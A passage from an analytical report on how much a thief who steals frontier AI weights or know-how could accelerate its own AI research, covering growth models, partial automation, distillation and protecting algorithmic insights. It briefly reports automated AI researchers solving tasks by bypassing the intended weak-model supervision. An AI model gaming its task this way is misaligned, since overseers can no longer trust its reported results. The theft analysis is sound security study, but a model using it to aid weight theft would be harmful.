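But a thief with a tenth of a leading developer's compute would still be working at a very large scale by the standards of these experiments. In the extrapolation, the total efficiency gain rises from about 20 times for runs of 10^16 calculations to 3,360 times for runs about a million times larger, an average factor of 2.3 for each tenfold increase in compute. A thief that trains with a tenth of the victim's compute would get a bit less than half the efficiency gain from the same ideas, and one with a hundredth would get about a fifth. This is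 in addition to the disadvantage of having less compute.

The thief could also have trouble finding the next important idea. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method may be valuable in large runs even if it helps little, or makes results worse, in small ones. From the stolen know-how, the thief would learn which methods had already worked for the victim at full scale, but not which new ones will.

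Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found ideas that favour large training runs because companies kept building larger data centres and wanted to use them. That would be encouraging for a developer with limited compute, because if compute stopped growing, researchers could look for ways to get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A thief could set its stolen AI researchers to work on the same problem, though how much they would find is unknown. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures both how much less compute an old capability needs and how much more capability a fixed amount of compute can produce. The second matters most to a thief that can't get more chips, but there were too few suitable models to test whether progress depends on scale.

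### The data that would help most

Two METR researchers co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and in a July 2026 note on it, METR calls the paper's calibration "very loose". The part of the feedback loop METR is least certain about is how much improvements in models speed up the discovery of better algorithms. METR doesn't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

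The companies have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish three things in particular:

- how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, including how much compute they used to train models released since 2024
- how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems
- how much AI contributes directly, such as the share of technical advances it produces.

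There are no public figures for how much companies spend on running AI for research, and this spending is changing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than it was in 2024. Dividing today's faster progress by the old growth in effort will give an *r* that is too high.

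A company could separate the effects of labour and compute more cleanly by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and measuring their progress. That experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether a thief's returns would be the same

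Better data from leading companies would still leave a gap, because a thief would be trailing those companies, and no published study seems to have measured a follower's returns to research.

A thief that gets only the weights still trains models with its own, older methods, so it has yet to make the easier improvements that the victim has already made. These may be even easier for the thief, because the victim's success proves that they exist.

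In the growth equation, however, easier ideas speed up the thief's progress without changing *r*. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different model, where more productive research can accelerate progress without affecting whether the gains compound. The thief's *r* would exceed the victim's only if *r* falls as software improves, which Eth and Davidson expect. Even then, the advantage would shrink as the thief's software improved.

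A follower's returns can also look higher than they are. Suppose its software becomes three times better every year while its own research effort grows by only 50% a year. Those rates give an *r* of 2.7. But if most of the improvement comes from copying the leader, the *r* for the follower's own research could be well below 1, and that would become clear only when it had nothing left to copy.

Having less compute for experiments could lower the thief's *r*. If experiments are equally informative at any size, less hardware only slows the thief down. But if important results appear only in large runs, a thief with little compute can do only a few of them, and adding AI researchers helps less and less. Nobody knows how large the runs would have to be.

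A thief may also be cut off from other researchers. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, organisations that share their improvements can achieve compounding gains together even when none could alone. Estimates based on a whole field, such as Ho and Whitfill's, include the benefits of sharing. Therefore, even if returns across the field are high enough for gains to compound, they could be too low for a thief that has to rely on its own discoveries, or for a victim whose rivals have stopped publishing.

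## A stolen model that can do only part of the research

When a model automates all of AI research, better software effectively adds researchers. A model stolen in late 2026 would still leave some of the work to people, and better software wouldn't increase their number. The thief's progress would depend on how much work is left for its staff and how quickly it shrinks.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI works out when AI progress could keep accelerating even though people must always do some of the tasks.

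### The work that stays with people

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI learns to do eight weeks of it instantly. The other two weeks of work still take two weeks, so the project goes only five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several economic models in which the tasks that are hardest to improve likewise limit growth, however fast AI does the rest.

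AI companies already see this happening. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

People still make most of the decisions about what to study. In one of Anthropic's experiments, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, though their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it.

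It is hard to say what share of research AI can do, because the answer depends on how much human involvement one allows. Anthropic's figure of 26% counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, adds that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously but at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories, and Claude itself rated how far AI had automated each one.

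### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks and separates two ways in which AI can improve:

- **Capability**, written α (alpha), is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much research AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

Doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency. On a given task, several adequate AI researchers can replace an excellent one, but no number of them can make up for a task that none of them can do.

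Suppose a laboratory has 100 people and can run 1,000 AI researchers, which can do half of the research tasks. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory may soon have a million AI researchers, but they can still do only that half, and the 100 people must do the rest. If only capability improves, the AI researchers can do more of the tasks, but there are still only 1,000 of them, so the laboratory can never do more research than 1,100 people could. In both cases ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows.

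Tadepalli uses the growth equation from the case of full automation, with total research output R in place of the AI workforce:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The symbols λ (the value of extra researchers) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) mean the same as before. The model adds three more quantities:

- η (eta) links the software level to efficiency. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η%.
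- μ (mu) links the software level to capability. When A rises by 1%, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%.
- σ (sigma) measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. At 0 it can't, and the slowest task sets the pace. As σ gets closer to 1, bottlenecks matter less.

With compute and human staff held constant, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these are above 1:

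r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The first, the efficiency returns, is *r* applied to the cost of running models. The second, the capability returns, applies the same idea to the human bottleneck. It counts doublings in the maximum amount of research the human staff could support with unlimited AI labour.

The smaller of r_E and r_C decides the long-run outcome. AI that learns new tasks very quickly can't sustain an acceleration if r_E is below 1, nor can AI that gets cheaper very quickly if r_C is below 1.

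### What recent progress implies

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent data and then runs 200,000 simulations that vary the uncertain inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns (r_E) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns (r_C) | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, since the inputs are too noisy. The firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

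The efficiency estimate is the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5 times) divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff at leading companies (about 2.4 times). Half the weight in the efficiency growth figure comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half comes from three studies of how much compute training needs. One implies gains of about 9% a year, while another implies that efficiency more than doubles each year. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

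Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly, from METR's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then uses 96 tasks that METR paid people to complete to estimate how much research work consists of tasks of each length. This estimate implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

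That last step looks like the weakest part of the capability estimate. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and r_C falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike choosing a research direction. The time horizon could therefore keep growing quickly while the work left for people hardly shrinks.

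No direct estimate of σ exists either. Tadepalli takes the central value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, and lets σ range from 0 to 0.83. With σ at 0 and everything else unchanged, r_C is about 1.3.

### Compute for training and experiments

The only compute in Tadepalli's model is the hardware that runs AI researchers. Training and experiments need no compute in the model, so neither can hold back progress there, although Tadepalli names experiments as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

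*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two very different estimates of how easily labour can replace compute in research, measured as an elasticity of substitution. The estimate is 2.58 when all research compute is counted, which would mean that extra researchers could easily make up for fewer experiments. When only experiments at the scale of the largest models are counted, it is about zero, so extra researchers would be useless without more compute.

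Efficiency returns are so close to 1 that even a mild bottleneck would stop the acceleration. The earlier correction for fixed experiment compute, with labour and experiments weighted equally, lowers the central r_E from 1.07 to just over 0.5.

The model also leaves out two things that would speed up progress. In the model, AI never automates all of research, and an AI with better research judgement than any person counts only as a more efficient worker on that task.

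### The ceiling on the thief's research

Tadepalli doesn't discuss theft, so the calculations from here on are an original extension of the model.

A stolen model arrives with a certain automated share α, which stays the same until the thief improves the model. If L is the number of able researchers on the thief's staff, the thief's research capacity can't exceed:

L (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

This ceiling holds even with unlimited hardware. In the next table, it is a multiple of what the staff could do alone.

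| Share of research automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 59 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 | 13,000 |

With the central σ of 0.61, a model that does half of the research lets 100 people do at most the work of about 600, and one that does 80% lets them do the work of at most about 6,200. The gain is this large because people move to the tasks that aren't automated, and AI does far more of the automated tasks than people ever did, which partly makes up for the shortage of work on the others. If σ is 0, extra AI work can't make up for that shortage, and the same models multiply the staff's output by only 2 and 5.

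The 26% row uses Anthropic's figure for August 2026 as if it were α. The real ceiling could be lower, because people still supervise the work Claude leads, or higher, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead.

A thief that already uses a weaker model gains less. If its own model does half of the research and the stolen one does 80%, the thief's ceiling rises about tenfold, from 6 times to 62 times.

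The share of research that the model automates may also fall after the theft. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats the extent to which better AI feeds back into further research as a property of the whole development process, not only of the model's autonomy. If the thief lacks the right tools, a model that tested its own ideas at the victim's laboratory may need a person to test them.

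### Why the gain is a level effect

While α stays fixed, the theft multiplies the thief's research capacity once, by a factor M. The thief's software at first improves M^λ times as fast as before. But capacity then stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so improvement slows again.

In the long run, the thief's growth rate returns to what its human staff would have sustained without the stolen model, and its software ends up M^*r* times better than it would have been. With *r* at 1 and σ at 0.61, a model that does half of the research makes the thief's software at most about 6 times better, and one that does 80% makes it at most about 62 times better.

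Making the stolen model cheaper to run gives the thief more AI researchers, which brings the thief closer to the limit but doesn't raise it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit in the software itself, where AI speeds up only some components and causes a temporary "growth spurt". If two necessary processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and the stolen model can improve only one of them, the run will still need at least half of its original compute, however much that process improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as with making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

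Anthropic is more optimistic about partial automation. It argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In Tadepalli's model, the compounding eventually stops if that percentage never shrinks, but the ceiling on research output could be so high that it hardly matters for years. If only 5% of research needs people, the ceiling is about 2,200 times what the staff could do alone when σ is 0.61, but only 20 times when σ is 0.

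The two sides also disagree about how much the remaining human work matters. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an essay sceptical of fast AI takeoffs, argues that research depends on exploring messy data, building intuitions and making risky bets on large runs. AI agents have since taken over much more of the experimental work than the essay predicted. Its argument still applies to decisions about which large runs to attempt. These are also the decisions where a mistake would set back a thief with little compute the most.

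### How improving the model restarts growth

Growth can speed up again once the thief uses the stolen model to build a version that does more of the work. With σ at 0.61, halving the share of tasks that need people raises the ceiling about sixfold, whether that share falls from 50% to 25% or from 10% to 5%.

How soon this happens depends on how much research the thief can add to what it stole. In the model, the difficulty of the next improvement depends on all the research behind the current software, including the victim's. Suppose the victim has 1,000 researchers and its staff has grown at the rate in Tadepalli's data. Its past research then adds up to about 1,200 years of one researcher's work. The thief has 100 researchers, enough hardware to run 20,000 AI researchers, and a stolen model that does half the research.

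At Tadepalli's central estimates, doubling cumulative research raises the automated share from 50% to about 80%, and doubling it again raises the share to about 92%. The next table compares a thief that switches to each improved model with one that keeps using the original copy. It assumes that λ is 1, so adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive.

| Doubling of cumulative research | Automated share at the start | Research capacity, in people | Time with improved models | Time with the original copy |
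|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 560 | 25 months | 25 months |
| Second | 80% | 4,800 | 6 months | 50 months |
| Third | 92% | 29,000 | 2 months | 100 months |

The first doubling takes the same time in both cases, so for two years an observer could not tell from the thief's pace of research which case applied. Without any AI, the same 100 people would need almost twelve years.

These times are optimistic because they assume that the thief needs no compute for experiments and knows how to turn its discoveries into a better model. Much of the speed-up comes from removing the human bottleneck, which can happen only once. When AI does nearly everything, the pace depends on the efficiency returns, r_E. If r_E is 1.07, each further doubling would be only slightly faster than the last. If it is below 1, progress slows again after the speed-up.

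The thief must also be able to raise α. It could do this by tuning the stolen model, giving it better tools, or training a successor. If none of these automates any of the tasks that still need people, the thief stays under the original ceiling.

### A thief with few able researchers

A thief's main disadvantage under full automation is its hardware, but when the model can do only part of the research, the thief's staff can matter more. The next table starts with a thief that has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run 200,000 AI researchers, and shows its research capacity as an equivalent number of people.

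| | Half automated | 80% automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original staff and compute | 5,600 | 40,000 | 201,000 |
| Twice the compute | 5,700 | 46,000 | 401,000 |
| Twice the staff | 10,900 | 65,000 | 202,000 |

When the model does half of the research, doubling compute adds only about 2% to the thief's capacity, while doubling the staff nearly doubles it. If the model does all of the research, extra compute adds far more than extra staff.

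Partial automation can therefore help a thief that has good researchers but little hardware. Suppose the victim has 2,000 researchers and a hundred times the thief's compute. With full automation, the victim has about a hundred times the thief's research capacity. If AI does 80% of the research, the victim has only about three times the thief's capacity, because most of its extra AI researchers have little to do. The real gap would be wider, since the victim could use its spare hardware for experiments.

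A group with the same compute but only 20 able researchers would gain much less from the theft. With a model that does 80% of the research, it would have the capacity of about 1,200 people, compared with 40,000 for the thief with a staff of 1,000. The model multiplies each group's own capacity by a similar factor, but the small group starts with far less. If nobody in the group could do the remaining tasks, its capacity would be zero.

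Even a count of 20 may be too high. The model treats all researchers as equally good at every task, but the tasks that AI can't do probably need the most experience. A good programmer who has never directed a large training run may add little, because the stolen AI can already program well.

Only further automation removes this disadvantage. If the stolen model could do all of the research, the group of 20 would have almost exactly the same research capacity as the laboratory of 1,000.

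## Stolen weights without the know-how that produced them

A thief that steals only the weights can immediately run a better AI researcher, but it still trains models the way it did before the theft. To see how much this holds the thief back, suppose the stolen model can do all of AI research and the thief has none of the victim's know-how.

In the growth equation used so far, the software level A both sets how much research labour a developer has and measures what that labour improves. For this thief, the two need separate quantities:

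- M is the level of the stolen model, which determines how much research labour the thief has.
- S is the level the thief could reach by training a model with its own methods. At the theft, S has the value S₀, which is lower than M.

### Why the loop stays open

The stolen model's discoveries improve the thief's methods, so S rises. But while S is below M, any model the thief trained would be a worse researcher than the stolen one. The thief therefore keeps running the stolen model, and its labour stays at CM. The feedback loop is open, because research improves the methods but better methods don't add to the research. (This assumes that the thief can't improve the stolen model directly, for example by tuning it.)

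The derivation below is original and depends on the same growth equation as the earlier results on theft. With CM as the labour and S as the level that research raises, the equation becomes:

dS/dt = δ (CM)^λ S^(1−β)

Multiplying both sides by βS^(β−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of S^β and removes S from the right:

d(S^β)/dt = βδ (CM)^λ

The right-hand side is constant, so S^β rises by the same amount every month. The percentage growth rate of S falls over time, and each doubling of S takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

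This slowdown happens even if *r* is above 1. An observer might conclude that the thief's gains were fading permanently, when the thief had not yet reached the point where gains could compound.

The loop closes when S reaches M. From then on, the thief can train a model at least as good as the stolen one, and each new discovery can improve its researchers. The wait is:

(M^β − S₀^β) / (βδ (CM)^λ)

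The wait is finite for any starting point. In this model, missing know-how delays compounding but can't prevent it.

### How long the wait might be

How far S₀ falls below M depends on how far the thief's methods lag behind the victim's. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a thief whose methods are two years behind needs eight times as much compute for the same performance, so S₀ is an eighth of M.

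Suppose λ is 0.6, *r* is 1, and a thief with a complete copy, including the know-how, would double its software level, S, every six months. With the weights alone, S first doubles in 2.1 months, then in 3.2, then in 4.9. The loop closes after 10.3 months, and S then doubles every six months. By that time, a complete copy would have made the thief's software 3.3 times better than the stolen model. A thief with only the weights therefore stays 10.3 months behind one with a complete copy.

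The next table repeats the calculation for other values of *r*, again assuming that the first doubling with a complete copy takes six months.

| Returns to research | Wait until the loop closes | Level a complete copy would have reached by then |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.75 | 8.2 months | 2.5 times M |
| *r* = 1 | 10.3 months | 3.3 times M |
| *r* = 1.5 | 13.1 months | 5.3 times M |

Oddly, the wait is longest when returns are highest. With λ fixed, a high *r* means ideas hardly get harder to find, so the past discoveries the thief must repeat to catch up are not much easier than the victim's next ones.

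Stealing some of the know-how as well raises S₀ and shortens the wait. With *r* at 1:

| Age of the thief's methods | S₀ | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | M/64 | 13.2 months |
| 2 years | M/8 | 10.3 months |
| 16 months | M/4 | 8.1 months |
| 8 months | M/2 | 4.9 months |
| Up to date | M | None |

The newest know-how is worth the most. If the thief in the example also stole methods that were eight months old, it would cut its wait by only about half, because it would still lack the discoveries the victim made in the last eight months.

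The table also suggests that the equation underestimates the delay for a badly informed thief. The wait never exceeds 14.4 months, however primitive the thief's methods, because the stolen AI researchers make the early discoveries so quickly. But a first doubling in about two months would be faster than a single large training run, which Forethought puts at about three months, so a thief that had to confirm its discoveries at full scale couldn't keep up that pace.

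Other assumptions matter more:

- **The pace of past progress.** Estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from 1.5 to 10 times. Over that range, methods that are two years old mean a wait of between 5.6 and 13.5 months.
- **Compute.** If the victim's software doubles every six months and the thief has a tenth of its hardware, the wait is about 41 months.
- **Productivity.** A thief without the victim's tools and tests probably has a lower δ, and half the δ doubles the wait.
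- **Partial automation.** If the stolen model does only part of the research, the thief's fixed research capacity takes the place of CM. For the earlier thief with 1,000 staff and compute for 200,000 AI researchers, a model that does 80% of the research would turn a wait of 10 months into about 27.

The formula also takes for granted that the thief has enough compute to train a model as good as the stolen one.

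### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this kind of know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems substantially better or cheaper. Some, such as the transformer or a better way of cleaning data, apply to the main training run. Others help developers tune a finished model or run it more efficiently. The definition leaves out weights, raw data and anything already public.

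A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. Many employees need some of those insights to do their jobs. An insight's value also has little to do with how easy it is to protect. A complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, but experts at a RAND workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could be revealed in a casual conversation.

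RAND's main recommendation is to divide the insights among teams so that few people know all of them. At the strictest of its five levels of protection, researchers would work in isolated buildings, accept limits on travel and do none of this work from home. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be expensive but disagreed about whether they were worth it.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, losing insights could wipe out a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model using people's judgements of its answers. A thief that had learned the technique before its publication would have gained no model but could have made each of its later models much more useful.

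RAND doesn't estimate how much harm losing any particular insight would do, but the example above allows a rough comparison. A thief with all of the know-how but no weights could have an equal model after one training run, or about three months, if it had the necessary data and compute. A thief with only the weights would need ten months to reach the same point. This supports RAND's view that some insights are worth more than any single model, though only for a thief that can train at that scale. RAND makes the same qualification, since a training recipe is of little direct use to anyone without the compute, data and engineers.

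Thieves who have the weights but none of the know-how may also be rare. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the methods too. But a thief would learn more from stolen code about the victim's current methods than about the ones it tried and abandoned.

### What the weights reveal

Banerjee thinks the weights would reveal to the thief the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, but little else about how the victim made the model.

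A thief might have to work out even the model's architecture. One answer in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, covers the case of a thief who has only a list of named blocks of numbers. It contains a rough guess that making sense of them could take one person anywhere from many months to millions of years, depending on how unusual the design is. The stolen model couldn't help, because the thief would have to finish this work before running it. The same answer describes the case as unrealistic, since the thief would probably get some of the code too.

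Researchers have had some success working backwards from weights to training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after tuning and picked out public documents that would produce a similar change. When sorting news articles, a model trained on these documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark.

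Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimated the proportions of different kinds of text used to tune a model. Their best average error was 0.046 for BERT, a small language model from 2018, and 0.104 for the smallest GPT-2. Guessing equal proportions gives an error of 0.154, so the method's error on GPT-2 was only about a third lower than guessing.

Both methods need the model's weights from before tuning, which a thief with only the finished model wouldn't have. Neither deals with the main training run of a leading model, and even a list of ingredients would be only part of the training recipe.

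A capable AI might read weights better than these statistical methods do. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small neural networks and asked what they had learned. Claude was good at recognising structure. In all 15 attempts on three language models with about seven million weights each, it found the component that copies earlier text. It was much worse at identifying the training data. One model was trained on English, one on Python code and one on Japanese in Roman letters, but Claude answered "English" every time.

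Kundu was repeating an earlier study in which GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts. The two studies used different networks, so they don't show which AI reads weights better. Claude gave the same answer all 15 times, so it was right about the English model every time. This shows how easily a guess can pass for a reading, and a thief would not have the correct answers to check against.

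### What the model remembers

A model could also have learned its developer's methods from training on the developer's internal documents. Banerjee considers such a model an exception to the view that weights reveal little, because a thief could ask it about those documents.

Models can reproduce such documents in detail. In late 2025, Richard Weiss noticed that Claude 4.5 Opus kept producing parts of a text about its character and values. Willison (2025) quotes Weiss as saying that ten attempts gave the same wording except for one missing parenthesis. According to The Decoder's *Leaked soul doc reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, Weiss pieced together the full document by comparing outputs from several copies of the model. Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic, confirmed that the document was real and that the company had used it in training.

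That document describes how Claude should behave, and Anthropic wanted Claude to absorb it. This doesn't mean Claude knows how Anthropic trains models. A reader replying to Banerjee doubts that developers put their methods into the training data at all.

That may be less true of a model built for the developer's own research, which would be more useful if it were trained on the company's code and past experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers not to train publicly available models on sensitive insights without a careful review, and to restrict any such training to models that stay inside the same security boundary. A theft takes the model outside that boundary. If the victim follows this advice, its internal research model is the one most worth stealing and also the most likely to contain the know-how.

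The victim could keep its know-how out of the weights by letting the model look up internal documents while it works, instead of training on them. The thief would then get a model that can use the victim's know-how but doesn't contain it.

### Training on the model's outputs

The thief can also train its own model on large amounts of text produced by the stolen one, a process called distillation. Other companies do this with models they can only reach through a paid service. The thief could run the stolen model as much as its own compute allowed and record all of the model's reasoning.

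In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes a stronger model's outputs as a starting point. They help a new model begin to reason or start working in an unfamiliar subject, but the developer still has to complete many more steps, including a great deal of reinforcement learning.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that most of the gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. The hard parts, which each developer has to work out for itself, are varying the problems, stopping the model from cheating and grading it reliably. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that trains on other models' outputs, and is arguing against the claim that Chinese laboratories depend on American models. The argument applies equally to a thief,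 whose stolen model would come without the victim's practice problems and graders.

A better teacher isn't always more useful either. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tested distillation during the main training run. With an eight-billion-parameter teacher, the student's improvement on unfamiliar text peaked at 8.9% when the teacher had trained on 100 billion tokens, and fell to 7.2% when it had trained on 300 billion. Lambert similarly reports that a smaller model is often the best teacher in later stages of training.

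Some skills transfer without training. *D-Skill* (2026) had a capable AI compare how a strong and a weak model handled the same tasks, then write instructions for the weak one. The instructions closed 75–95% of the gap on spreadsheets, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles. They worked for planning, checking and using tools, but they couldn't give the weak model abilities it lacked, such as calculating further ahead.

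At best, distilling the stolen model would give the thief a copy of what it already has. Research automation compounds only if the thief can produce a model that is better at research than the stolen one, and that requires methods that work without a stronger teacher.

### Rediscovering the methods

One reply is that an AI able to do all of AI research can work out the missing methods for itself. The two-quantity model already includes this, since S rises through rediscovery, but its growth equation may not give the right speed.

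The thief might progress faster than the equation predicts, because it doesn't have to discover everything from scratch. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, notes that a capability tends to cost less to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, partly because knowledge spreads. Developers of open models also publish a good deal about how they train them. Lambert uses developers' papers to list the training stages for two Chinese models from early 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. A thief could start from recipes like these and ask the stolen model to improve them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some insights give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else finds them, though the advantage from others may last for years.

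There is little direct evidence of how well AI can rebuild a training process. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes PostTrainBench, a test in which an AI agent has ten hours and one chip to build the whole process that turns a raw language model into a useful one. The agents could do the work, but not as well as people. The test dates from March 2026, so newer agents would probably do better. But ten hours on one chip is far below the scale at which a leading developer works.

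Automated researchers can also score well in ways that miss the point of the research. In Anthropic's experiment with a weak model supervising a stronger one, the AI agents found ways to solve the maths and coding tasks without using the weak model's supervision. Anthropic's researchers noticed and used a different task for the main search. A thief without experienced staff might mistake such a result for a rediscovered method and find the error only after an expensive training run.

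The most important methods may take the longest to rediscover if, like the transformer, they show their full value only in large training runs. A thief with many AI researchers but little hardware could quickly rediscover methods whose benefits appear in small experiments, but would take much longer to find the others.

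## Improving the stolen model without training a new one

The thief can avoid some of those delays by improving the stolen model directly, for example by giving it better tools or training it a little further, instead of running it unchanged until it can train a better one. This can take days or weeks instead of months, and every copy in the thief's data centre then benefits. The feedback loop can therefore start before the thief's own training methods have caught up with the victim's. How far the loop goes depends on how much better one set of weights can get.

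### Better researchers or more of them

Some improvements make each AI researcher better, while others let the thief run more of them. The times below are this report's own rough estimates for a thief with a working laboratory.

| Improvement | What it involves | Effect on the AI researchers | Time until they benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | Clearer instructions, worked examples, access to search or code | Better, but fewer if they write more per task | Hours to days |
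| Scaffolding | A program that divides work among copies, keeps notes and checks results | Better, but usually fewer | Days to weeks |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on examples of good work | Better at tasks like the examples | Days to weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | Further training on the model's own attempts at problems a computer can grade | Better at those problems and similar ones | Weeks to months |
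| Cheaper inference (running the model) | Code and compression that reduce the cost of each token | More numerous or faster, but no better | Days to weeks |

Suppose a thief can run 200,000 AI researchers, and a new scaffold makes each one use ten times as many tokens. The same hardware can then run only 20,000. The scaffold is still worth using if each researcher now does the work of more than ten of the old ones, or can do something that no number of them could. New abilities matter most while people still have to do part of the research.

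Halving the compute needed for inference doubles the number of AI workers the same hardware can run, but some of these savings can be made only once. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the model file to a quarter of its size and leaves few bits to remove.

Larger savings are possible if a small model can take over a routine job. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that Locus, software from the startup Intology that uses language models to do research, trained a language model for the app-building company Bubble that makes fewer errors at about a hundredth of the cost. A thief could likewise train small models on the stolen model's answers, use them for routine research tasks, and keep the stolen model for hard ones.

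### Measuring the gains in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic estimate of how much such improvements help. It expressed each one as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve the model by the same amount. If a search tool raises a model's test score from 60% to 70%, and reaching 70% without the tool would take five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

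The table gives some of their results. It shows the one-time compute as a share of the compute used in the original training, and the compute needed to run the model as a multiple of what it needed before.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 |
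| An agent scaffold for programming | Over 10 | None | 80 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions | Over 22 | 0.04% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |

Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as the original training. If the victim trained the model for three months, fine-tuning with 1% of that compute would take less than a day on the same hardware, or about nine days for a thief with a tenth of the hardware.

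Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations is a form of distillation, so it could give the thief cheaper models but not a better one.

The gains are less impressive than they look. Each one applies to particular benchmarks, and a model that gets much better at maths puzzles may be only slightly better at research. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that researchers tend to publish the tests where their method does best. A gain can also look large because extra training compute helps little on that test.

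Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gain from combining techniques falls well below the product of their separate gains, though they had too little data to test this. In one of their examples, developers added six techniques one after another to AlphaCode, a programming model. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six additions slightly lowered the score. Some techniques may also give only a one-time gain. For example, once a model submits its most common answer out of many attempts, there may not be a much better way to choose.

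Since 2023, developers have built many of these techniques into their models. Today's leading models already reason at length and use tools without being told to, so a stolen model would come with much of the 2023 gains, and the thief couldn't get those gains again by applying the same techniques. Developers also do far more reinforcement learning now, so the 1% figure probably no longer covers a full round of further training.

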